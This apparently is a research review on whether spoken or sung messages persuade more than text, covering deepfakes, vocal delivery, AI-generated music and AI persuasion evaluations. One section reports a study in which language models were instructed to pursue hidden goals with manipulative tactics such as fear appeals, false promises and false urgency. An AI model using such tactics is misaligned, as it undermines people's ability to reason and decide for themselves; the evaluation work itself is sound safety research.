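A song has a voice as well as a tune, so part of its persuasive effect might come from hearing the words rather than reading them. Researchers can test this with speech and video by giving people the same words to hear or to read. Political videos are slightly more persuasive than their transcripts, by perhaps two or three points on a 0 to 100 scale. There is much less evidence on sound without pictures. A speaker's delivery may matter at least as much as whether people hear or read the words.

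### Political videos and their transcripts

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 video clips on 7,609 Americans in two experiments. The first used 48 political adverts on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, including some with no political content, such as a demonstration of handwashing. For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript or receive neither. The transcripts reproduced everything people could hear and described the important pictures, so viewers and readers received nearly the same information.

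The researchers measured belief and attitude separately. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they asked people how sure they were that Sanders had said this, and then how strongly they agreed that public college should be free. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison and outcome | Political adverts | Covid-19 clips |
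|---|---|---|
| Video minus text: belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Video minus text: attitude | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Video minus text: willingness to share | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Video minus text: interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Text minus no message: attitude | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, video would raise belief that the event happened by about 7 points but attitudes by only 2 or 3. The samples were large enough to make an average advantage of more than 4 points on attitudes very unlikely. Across clips, the largest estimated advantage on attitudes was smaller than the smallest on belief, although the statistical model makes the clips look more alike by pulling their estimates towards the average.

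Two points is a small change in a person's opinion, so the title's word "minimal" is fair in absolute terms. But reading the transcript of an advert changed attitudes by only about two points, so watching the advert roughly doubled the effect.

Video's larger effect was on belief, which would be of little use to a songwriter. Footage is good evidence that Sanders said something, but nobody who hears the bridge song doubts that the singer sang about night buses. The campaign needs people to accept that the buses will run and that the toll is worth paying, which is closer to the question about agreement, where video had only a small advantage.

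The experiments can't show how much of the advantage came from sound, because the videos added both voices and moving pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues also point out that a transcript is dull to read, so video might have a smaller advantage over a well-written article. Its advantage might be larger on social media, where a video may attract people who would scroll past text, because everyone in the experiments had to look at the message they were given. The researchers measured attitudes only straight after each message, so the advantage may fade.

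A health trial suggests that format could also affect behaviour. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes an online programme that gave Dutch adults personalised advice on avoiding obesity. Compared with a control group, people who received either version consumed fewer calories, but only those who received the video version had a lower body mass index. The body mass index result is weaker evidence for video than it sounds, because one version can reach statistical significance and the other narrowly miss it even when their true effects are the same.

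### Fabricated video, audio and text

In January 2024, about 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and encouraged them to skip the state's primary election. Such calls worry people partly because a familiar voice seems harder to doubt than a written claim. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this idea in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Their experiment is useful here because one group heard the message without pictures.

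In autumn 2020, researchers showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed containing real news about candidates in that year's Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds contained a real attack advert or no additional item. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video and the text each deceived 42% of the people who were shown them, and the audio deceived 44%.

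If the six groups were of similar size, each had about 950 people. The data would then be consistent with audio deceiving between about 2 percentage points fewer people than text and about 6 points more. The video made people feel more negative towards Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack advert did.

This seems to conflict with the finding that video makes events more believable, and the difference is probably not due to chance. If underlying belief follows a bell curve, an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations would have raised the share of people deceived from 42% to about 52%, which the experiment should have detected. The results may differ because Wittenberg and colleagues used genuine footage. They caution that their findings may not apply to deepfakes, which can contain visible or audible flaws. People may also judge a scandal mainly by whether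 it sounds like something the politician would do.

A second task supports the idea that content matters. The same participants tried to pick out deepfakes from a series of news clips. 21% recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, but 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. The clips also differed in quality and setting, so content may not explain the whole gap.

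PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a similar result from an Irish study. A student made up stories about two Irish politicians and presented them as audio, video or text. The stories could mislead people, but the audio and video versions were not clearly more misleading than the text.

### What a persuasive voice does

None of these comparisons distinguishes between ways of speaking, but the same sentence can sound confident, bored or sarcastic. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) varied only the prosody. They had 24 people read the same positive review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade a listener to buy it. Then 713 other people each heard one of the recordings and rated the television from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.17 after a persuasive reading and 5.01 after a normal one (d = 0.15).

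A second experiment, with 49 speakers and 1,104 listeners, gave a similar result (d = 0.18). In the third, 45 speakers wrote their own reviews of a task that the 1,086 listeners thought they might have to do. The persuasive voice had a larger effect (d = 0.28), or about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers also asked some of these speakers to write persuasively, which made no significant difference to listeners' attitudes.

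In the third experiment, listeners were more likely to say that the speaker was trying to persuade them when they heard the persuasive voice, but the voice still worked. In the first experiment, telling listeners that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer made them like the television less, but the voice had a similar effect with or without this warning.

Van Zant and Berger think the persuasive voice works by making the speaker sound confident. Listeners rated speakers who used that voice as more confident, and the higher they rated a speaker's confidence, the more they liked the product. But the researchers measured confidence without varying it separately, so liking the television being reviewed might also make its reviewer seem more confident.

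The recordings show that the speakers talked louder, faster and at a higher pitch when they tried to persuade, and varied their loudness more. Only loudness and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. Controlling for both reduced the estimated effect of the persuasive voice only from 0.10 to 0.09 standard deviations, so most of what made the voices persuasive is still unidentified.

Turning the sound down may not cancel the effect, because people who raise their voices also produce proportionally more high-frequency sound, which remains at any playback volume. This difference seemed to explain much of the effect of loudness. However, the microphones had no windscreens, so louder speech may also have produced clearer recordings.

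*Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews other signs of a confident voice. Speakers tend to sound confident when they talk loudly, fairly fast and at a low pitch, and when their pitch falls at the end of a sentence. In experiments with digitally altered recordings, a low pitch also made a message more persuasive. Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their pitch when trying to persuade, so people don't necessarily know how to sound confident.

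But a confident voice doesn't always help. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tested its effect with strong and weak arguments in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*. In their first experiment, 277 people at a Spanish university heard a speech in favour of a tax on junk food. The strong version cited an Oxford professor and said the tax would fund several health programmes. The weak version relied on sources such as an unnamed college student and said the tax would pay for only part of the programmes for a few people. The researchers edited the last word of about half the sentences so that the pitch either fell, as in a statement, or rose, as in a question.

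In the second experiment, 321 Canadian students heard a different speaker talk about a plan for students to work in return for tuition. The third used the junk food tax again, with 447 people in Britain, and changed either a quarter or three-quarters of the sentences. The table shows how much higher attitudes were with falling pitch than with rising pitch, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Share of sentences changed | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
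|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | About half | +0.38 | −0.24 |
| Canada | About half | +0.38 (significant) | −0.47 (significant) |
| Britain | Three-quarters | +0.40 | −0.36 |
| Britain | One quarter | +0.19 | +0.47 |

In the first two experiments, falling pitch had no overall effect, because the gain with strong arguments and the loss with weak ones roughly cancelled out. The researchers suggest that people think harder about what a confident speaker says, so the quality of the argument matters more. Consistent with this, 76% of the thoughts the Canadian students wrote down were relevant to the message after falling pitch, compared with 67% after rising pitch.

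The last row of the table doesn't fit the others. When only a quarter of the sentences changed, falling pitch, if anything, helped the weak arguments. The researchers think listeners need to hear the pattern more often before it makes them think harder, but the result could also mean that the effect is unreliable. The researchers did not preregister any of the experiments. They also report a fourth, unpublished experiment in which the difference between strong and weak arguments was not significant, though the difference was still significant when they combined all four.

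If the explanation is right, a confident delivery could hurt the bridge campaign. The line "And the buses run till dawn" makes a claim without evidence, and if the voice gets people to think about that claim, they may ask where it comes from.

These findings are harder to apply to singing. A speaker can let the pitch fall on "dawn" to sound certain, but in a song the composer has chosen the note. The singer can still vary the loudness and tone, although a producer may even out the loudness afterwards. The experiments also compared one way of speaking with another and had no group that read the text, so they can't show whether the persuasive voices persuaded people more than the text would have.

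### Conversations with AI voices

Speech generators can change a speaker's apparent sex without changing the rest of the system. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but each was randomly assigned a male or a female voice.

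On average, male and female voices were equally persuasive. But female voices, unlike male ones, were less persuasive when expressing positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. An evaluator who tested one voice on one topic could easily miss this difference. The best singer for a campaign song may depend on the lyrics.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the AI, so it can't show whether typing would have been less persuasive. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested both formats in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants discussed a statement with OpenAI's GPT-5, such as that social media makes people stupid. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the AI's messages and at the end. In one group, 32 people typed, and in another, 24 used audio. Both groups moved significantly further towards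 the AI's position than a control group that discussed something unrelated.

This shows that an AI can persuade people in a spoken conversation, but it provides little evidence about whether sound helps. The researchers compared each of the two groups with the control group, not with each other. People in the audio group also saw a transcript while they talked, so they could read every argument as well as hear it. The groups were also so small, with 24 people in one and 32 in the other, that a difference would have to be about 0.76 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly seven to nine times video's advantage over text on attitudes. Judging from the totals, the control group had only about nine people.

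A larger experiment used speech alone. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the AI to maintain one position or the other, or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views, which helps separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking and speaking about the question.

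Opinions moved towards whichever position the AI maintained, and moved further when it held that feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved in that direction when the AI had no assigned position, so an evaluator can't assume that a conversation with an uninstructed AI is a neutral comparison. The AI flattered or accommodated almost everyone, but this was not associated with how much they changed their minds. The experiment had no text group, so it can't show whether the voice contributed to any of these changes.

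Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing AI voices with text as sparse. One randomised trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, using text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. The trial measured whether people came to prefer emotional support from AI, and the conversations were not designed to change their views on anything else. It does show that researchers can keep people in separate voice and text groups for a month, about as long as a campaign might play a jingle.

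Another drawback of using conversation to test the effect of sound is that speaking instead of typing affects what people say. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI. Students used about 263 more words when they spoke than when they typed, and covered a wider range of ideas. They chose the format themselves, but the comparison adjusts for differences between students and between topics. If people who talk to an AI change their minds more than people who type, the reason might be the voice, the longer discussion or their own arguments. A recording avoids this problem because it contains the same words however people respond.

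### Radio and repeated exposure

Outside the laboratory, radio lets people hear a political message without seeing the speaker. The classic example is a 1960 presidential debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* recounts that radio listeners thought Nixon had won, while television viewers thought Kennedy had. But people were not randomly assigned to radio or television, and radio listeners may have been more favourable to Nixon from the start. Druckman later found that people who saw the debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who only heard it.

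The debate is evidence about what pictures add to sound, so it can't show whether hearing a message persuades more than reading it. It was also a single broadcast, whereas an advert can run for weeks. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research, including a randomised field experiment by Gerber and colleagues, as evidence that televised political adverts affect voters only briefly. If the same is true of songs, playing one every morning might maintain a small effect without building a large one.

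Suppose the bridge campaign plays its song ten times a day for a month on a radio station that reaches half the towns in the county. Support for the toll rises by 6 points in those towns and by 1 point in the others. If the towns were otherwise alike, the broadcasts raised average support by about 5 points in the towns they reached, even though many residents never heard them. This estimate includes effects that a ten-minute experiment would miss, such as neighbours arguing about the song.

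But it wouldn't show that the increase came from the sound. People in those towns also learned about the night buses, perhaps for the first time, and were reminded of them up to three hundred times. A leaflet through the door every morning might have raised support by 5 points too. To find out, the campaign would need a third set of towns where residents received the same words in print and read them as often as other people heard the song.

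## Do people respond to AI-generated music as they do to human music?

People wrote and performed nearly all the songs in the experiments on memory, earworms and attitudes. The findings about memory probably apply to generated songs too, because a repeated melody helps listeners predict the next word whether a person or an AI composed it. Listeners often can't tell generated music from human music, and may like it about as much. Knowing that a song is AI-generated may make them engage with it slightly less, but the evidence conflicts.

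### Telling the songs apart

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in which each pair contained one AI-generated and one human-made song. The AI songs came from posts by Suno users on Reddit, so the researchers had no influence on the prompts. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of work by independent artists, which predates Suno. Listeners could identify the first song, the second, both or neither as AI-generated, or say they couldn't tell.

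The experiment used a crossover design, in which every participant experienced both conditions. Each person heard, in random order, two pairs of songs drawn at random from a small pool and two pairs that a computer program had rated as very similar in sound. A fifth pair, the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song whose first line says it isn't human, tested whether participants were paying attention. Of the 653 people who logged on, the researchers kept the 308 who passed this check and knew none of the other songs.

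Listeners picked one song as the AI-generated one in 57% of their answers. When they did, they were right 53% of the time with random pairs, which is not significantly better than guessing, and 66% of the time with similar pairs. Among songs with lyrics, accuracy on similar pairs was 75%. Listeners may have recognized the AI songs by their vocals, which they mentioned more than anything else when explaining their choices. Across all answers, including "both", "neither" and "can't tell", they correctly identified the AI song only 34% of the time.

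The AI song may be easier to spot in a similar pair because the two songs differ in little except their origin. Most differences between a metal track and a dance track, for example, have nothing to do with AI. Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity itself improves detection. However, the similar and random pairs contained different songs, and some AI songs may be easier to spot than others. In their main statistical model, which allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the advantage of similar pairs was significant only at the looser 10% level.

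Outside an experiment, people usually hear one song at a time and aren't listening for signs of AI, so they would probably be worse at recognizing AI songs. The AI songs in the experiment dated from February 2025 or earlier, and songs from newer generators may be harder to detect.

*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that 97% of the 9,000 participants in a 2025 Deezer and Ipsos survey could not distinguish AI music from human music. Such a figure depends on what counts as success. Someone who is right 60% of the time would get four pairs in a row right only 13% of the time, so almost everyone can fail a strict test even if they do somewhat better than chance.

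### Liking a track and feeling its mood

AI-generated music might affect listeners differently from human music even when they can't identify it as AI-generated. In September 2024, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri had 152 people listen to four one-minute instrumentals. Suno generated one calming and one upbeat track, and Myndstream, a wellness music company, composed the other two from the same prompts. For each mood, listeners chose the track they preferred and the track that better conveyed the intended emotion.

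Listeners preferred the AI track in 51% of cases and the human track in 43%, with the rest undecided. But they judged the human track more effective in 59% of cases and the AI track in 34%. Campaign planners who choose the jingle listeners like best may therefore not get the one that best creates the intended mood.

The study used only one pair of tracks for each mood, so the result may reflect those four tracks more than AI music in general. Ray Chaudhuri also works for Myndstream, which made the human tracks. The researchers used Suno's output after a single round of generation, whereas a campaign could generate two hundred tracks and keep the best.

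One group of listeners had to guess which tracks were AI-generated. They did much worse with the calming pair, where 80% thought the human track was AI-generated. Random guessing is very unlikely to produce that result, so they evidently heard a difference but misinterpreted it. Of the 34 people in this group who preferred the calming AI track, 32 thought a person had made it. They may have liked it because they thought it was human, or the other way around.

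Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Striking a Chord*, members of Generation Z rated a human pop sample above one from Udio for emotion and for how much they would want to replay it. But Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study by Grötschla and colleagues in which people generally preferred AI songs to songs by independent artists.

The choice of generator may explain some of the disagreement. In Iversen's *Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response* (2026), 41 people rated three instrumentals made to the same brief for a drinks commercial. The track from the AI generator Suno averaged 3.42 out of 5 overall, the human producer's track 3.27, and the track from Stable Audio, another generator, 2.73. Suno's lead over the producer was not statistically significant, and listeners found its track much less creative than the producer's. A finding that people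 dislike "AI music" may therefore apply to one generator and not another.

### When listeners know that AI made the music

Researchers can test how knowing that music is AI-generated affects listeners by putting different labels on the same music. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) had 178 people each rate 18 excerpts from a set of 76 AI-generated instrumentals. They told one group that the music was AI-generated, told another that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess whether each track was by a human or AI. Average liking was 2.88 out of 5 with the AI label and 3.18 with the soundtrack label. The gap equals about 7 or 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but some of it could come from the appeal of film music rather than dislike of AI.

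People with more positive attitudes to AI liked the music more (r = 0.37). When the researchers adjusted for these attitudes, personality and other differences, the soundtrack group's lead fell to 0.21 points and was no longer significant. They concluded that attitudes to AI largely explained the effect of the label. That conclusion is doubtful because the 95% interval for the adjusted lead, −0.02 to 0.43, includes the original gap as well as zero. The researchers also asked about attitudes after people had heard the music, when the labels might already have influenced their answers.

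Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, measured whether people imagined a story while they listened. In their first study, 99 Americans were more likely to imagine a story when they believed that a person had composed the piece. But imagining a story might have led them to believe that the composer was human.

In the second study, the researchers therefore assigned the labels themselves. They played 300 Americans eight piano clips, four by composers such as Mozart and Ravel and four that a program called AIVA had modelled on them. People imagined a story for 57% of the clips labelled as human and 50% of those labelled as AI. They rated their stories as less engaging when the clip was labelled as AI, at 3.23 compared with 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 6, a difference equal to about 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Whether a human or AIVA had actually composed the clip made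 no significant difference.

*An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment by Chia, Hartanto and Tong in which 64 students in Singapore heard 30-second choruses from eight pop songs made with Suno. The researchers credited half the songs to invented humans such as "Victoria Moore" and half to AI composers such as "TuneSoft". The AI label did not reduce liking, mental imagery or willingness to buy the song, and students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when a song was credited to AI.

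| Experiment | Listeners | Music | Alternative to the AI label | Result with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Holmes | 300 US adults | Piano, half of it AI-composed | "Composer: Human" | Fewer and less engaging stories |
| Chia and colleagues | 64 students in Singapore | AI pop with vocals | Invented human name | No penalty, stronger positive emotions |
| Stammer and colleagues | 178 German and English speakers | AI instrumentals in 15 styles | Film soundtrack | Lower liking, but not significantly after adjustment |
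| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri | 152 people recruited online | Two AI and two human instrumentals | AI and human labels swapped | AI tracks preferred less often |

In the last experiment, 41% of people preferred the calming AI track when the labels were correct, compared with 72% when the labels were swapped and it was labeled as human-made. For the upbeat track, the figures were 37% and 50%. The labels had no significant effect on which track people thought conveyed the mood better.

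Genre could explain part of the conflict. *AI composer bias* (Shank, Stefanik and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI label made people like classical music less but had no effect on how much they liked electronic music. The paper suggests that the label doesn't clash with electronic music because it already sounds artificial. That explanation may not extend to pop, even though polished pop may also sound artificial. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes a working paper by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement in which people would pay less for AI music once they knew its origin, and the drop came mainly from pop listeners. Stammer and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect varied by genre.

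The tasks also differed. Someone listening to a piano piece has to invent any story, and may not bother if they think nobody meant anything by the music, while a pop song's lyrics already suggest one.

The Singapore study is also the weakest of the four on sample size. If its ratings varied about as much as those in Wu and Holmes' study, it had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the drop in engagement that they found. The researchers started with 90 students and excluded those who guessed the study's purpose or weren't paying attention. Those who guessed the purpose may have paid the most attention to the labels.

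A small penalty therefore seems likely for some music and some audiences, though it's unclear which. None of these experiments measured responses to a message. The driver might think less of the bridge song after learning that the grandmother singing it doesn't exist, but still have the same opinion of the toll.

### A generated soundtrack in a real advert

Iversen also tested generated music in a real campaign. In autumn 2024, two versions of a 15-second animated advert for wall paint ran on Facebook and Instagram for ten days. They were identical except for the music, which was a mellow instrumental from Suno in one and a similar royalty-free track in the other.

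| Soundtrack | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | 23,055 | 206 | 0.89% |
| Royalty-free | 29,625 | 246 | 0.83% |

The difference was not significant (p = 0.46), and Iversen concludes that AI music can be a good substitute in a supporting role. That may be true, but the test was too small to establish it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.23 percentage points, so the Suno track could have had any effect from reducing clicks by about 12% to increasing them by about 28%. The campaign would have needed to show each advert about 200,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase.

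The two adverts may also have reached different people. They had the same daily budget, but Meta's system showed the royalty-free version 28% more often. Many people may not have heard the music. Iversen cites an estimate that about 85% of Facebook users browse without sound. If that applied here, a soundtrack that made listeners a third more likely to click would have raised the overall click rate by only about 5%. The experiment had no silent version, so it can't show whether either track was better than no music.

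The experiment measured clicks, but someone might click because their kitchen needs painting, without thinking any better of the brand. It didn't measure whether people liked the paint or remembered the advert. The music had no words, so the results provide little evidence about jingles.

### Songs that teach

The experiment that comes closest to testing a generated message is from education. *KoroT-3E* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that turns computer science concepts into songs, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for the lyrics and Suno for the music. The researchers gave 36 beginners 20 minutes to learn each of two topics, the basic architecture of a computer and linear regression (fitting a line to data). Half made songs with the tool and used them to study, while the others read the text. Everyone took tests straight afterwards, a day later and a week later.

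| Test | Architecture: songs | Architecture: text | Regression: songs | Regression: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 86% | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| One day later | 85% | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| One week later | 78% | 70% | 74% | 65% |

The song group scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher every time, but only the last regression result was statistically significant. With 18 people in each group, every difference is uncertain by roughly 9 to 13 points either way. Yuan and colleagues also report a significant overall advantage for each topic, but they treated each person's three scores as if they came from three different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

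Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from the music. People tend to remember material better when they produce it themselves, which is one reason the researchers had learners make their own songs. The song group also got a simplified, rhyming version of the text. A group that used the tool to write lyrics and then heard them spoken might have done just as well.

In interviews, some learners described earworms. One said they got "hooked" on a line or two, which helped them recall related points, and another could still vividly remember the AI-generated male voice. The researchers interviewed only ten people, all from the song group, so we can't tell from these remarks whether earworms improved the scores.

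Other projects provide even less evidence about what the singing adds. Pilli (2025), in *Singing to Remember*, had a robot present Suno songs to Dutch children to teach them foreign words, but there was no comparison group. Wu (2025), in *Designing Singing Syllabi with Virtual Avatars*, describes how to turn a course syllabus into a song for an animated singer, but leaves testing whether students remember the content to future research.

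Delayed tests of generated audio are practical. *Ears for examinations* reports a study of AI-generated revision podcasts that included 239 medical students in India and tested their knowledge before the podcasts, straight afterwards and 30 days later. But the podcasts were speech rather than music, and the tests measured knowledge rather than opinions of a policy or product.

No known experiment in teaching, health or advertising compares a generated song with the same words spoken, and none measures whether a generated song changes attitudes to its message. A health department considering a generated song to promote vaccination could therefore find some evidence that people might like the song, and a little that they might remember its content, but none that it would make them more favourable to vaccines than a spoken announcement would.

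## What do current AI persuasion evaluations test, and what do they miss?

In the largest evaluations of AI persuasion, people type to a chatbot about politics and then rate a policy. These studies measure changes in attitude well, and some also test whether people act on the message or whether the effect lasts. They are of little direct help with generated songs, because only one of the main evaluations tested an AI's voice and none tested music or repeated exposure to the same message.

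### Persuasion by text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved final ratings by about 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

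Some participants read a 200-word message from an AI instead of talking to one. Reading a message is closer to hearing a song, because a listener can't raise objections and get a reply. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points, or 41%, more than its written message did, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

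A longer follow-up found that much less of the effect lasted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than every group, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points even though they had helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Measuring opinions only right after the conversations would have overstated the AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold.

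*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos, which resemble a jingle more than a debate does. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants. In the first, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that US states charge their residents. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 14. Because these figures are changes in the share of supporters, they aren't comparable with movements on a 0 to 100 scale.

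The chatbots could respond to objections, and they wrote a median of 614 words, far more than people normally say in a minute, so the result doesn't show that text is more persuasive than video. The researchers asked for opinions only immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the video or the chatbots had the longer-lasting effect.

Their second experiment retested Grok 4 alongside three newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 19 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (15) and Grok 4 (12). The overall averages are uncertain, but on the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, Claude's lead over Grok was unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of AI system can therefore matter, as it did when listeners rated instrumentals from Suno and Stable Audio differently. All of these models now have more capable successors.

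### Attempts at manipulation and their success

Google DeepMind's main evaluation concerns manipulation, which the company treats as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in nine studies covering public policy, investments and food supplements.

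About a third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments. Everyone gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers call these ratings beliefs, but the public policy ratings are closer to attitudes, since participants were rating whether to support a policy.

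The researchers also tested whether people would act on their opinions. In the policy studies, participants could agree to sign a petition and donate some of their bonus, worth $3 in the US, to a group campaigning for their side. The petition and the group were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. In the other studies, they could put bonus money into an investment or a trial of a supplement.

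The researchers measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) and how well it succeeds (efficacy). To measure propensity, they had a second language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the other. To measure efficacy, the researchers compared how often people changed their minds or committed themselves after talking to each model with how often they did so after reading the cards.

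The model that made more attempts did not consistently succeed more often. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Neither significantly increased donations. The manipulative version did better on some measures in the investment and supplement studies.

Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds. The appeals may have backfired, or the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

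The same distinction is useful for music generators. When Terrecon asked Suno, Udio and other services for pro-Russian war songs, it tested something similar to propensity, namely whether the services would produce propaganda on request. It didn't test whether the songs changed listeners' minds. Counting tactics in a transcript would also miss anything the sound contributes. If the bridge campaign generated a song with harmless words, a menacing bass line and a singer who sounds frightened, a program that read only the lyrics would find no appeal to fear.

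Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and did not assess the use of AI to generate content for influence campaigns. Their evaluation would exclude a generated propaganda song for both reasons.

### Attitudes and actions

Most evaluations measure only attitudes, on the assumption that whatever changes people's opinions most will also change their actions most. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with real petitions. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 adults in the UK, chatbots encouraged participants to sign petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address.

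The persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and conversation types in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

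These correlations are too imprecise to rule out a useful link. With 15 and 8 data points, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, respectively. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

Other results from the experiments are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures. It increased signing by 16 percentage points, compared with an average of about 20 for the other strategies. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did.

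This matters for songs, because they may be better at rousing supporters than at winning over opponents. In the Israeli experiment, for example, patriotic songs seemed to increase pride mainly among people on the right and in the centre. If the bridge song has a similar effect, it could gain hundreds of signatures from residents who already favoured the toll, yet leave the average attitude unchanged. An evaluation that recorded only attitudes would not detect this effect.

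### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice

The main precedent for an evaluation with sound is OpenAI's test of how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, done around the time of its release. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a study of more than 3,800 people. The participants lived in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race easily, presumably so that the experiment couldn't affect a close election.

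Some participants heard an audio clip voiced by GPT-4o or a clip made by a human. Others had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o or with another person. The researchers measured how much each changed people's hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human ones, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones.

These ratios don't show how far opinions moved. The AI clip shifted preferences by 3.9 points if the human clip shifted them by 5, but by less than 0.8 points if the human clip shifted them by 1.

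When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. If these are percentage points, the effects had practically disappeared. After this second survey, OpenAI played participants clips in favour of the opposing view to undo any lasting influence, so those clips can't have caused the fading.

In the UK study, more than a third of the effect of text conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, but this doesn't show that spoken persuasion fades faster than written persuasion. The American participants reported party preferences, which may return to normal sooner than views on the individual policies that the UK participants discussed.

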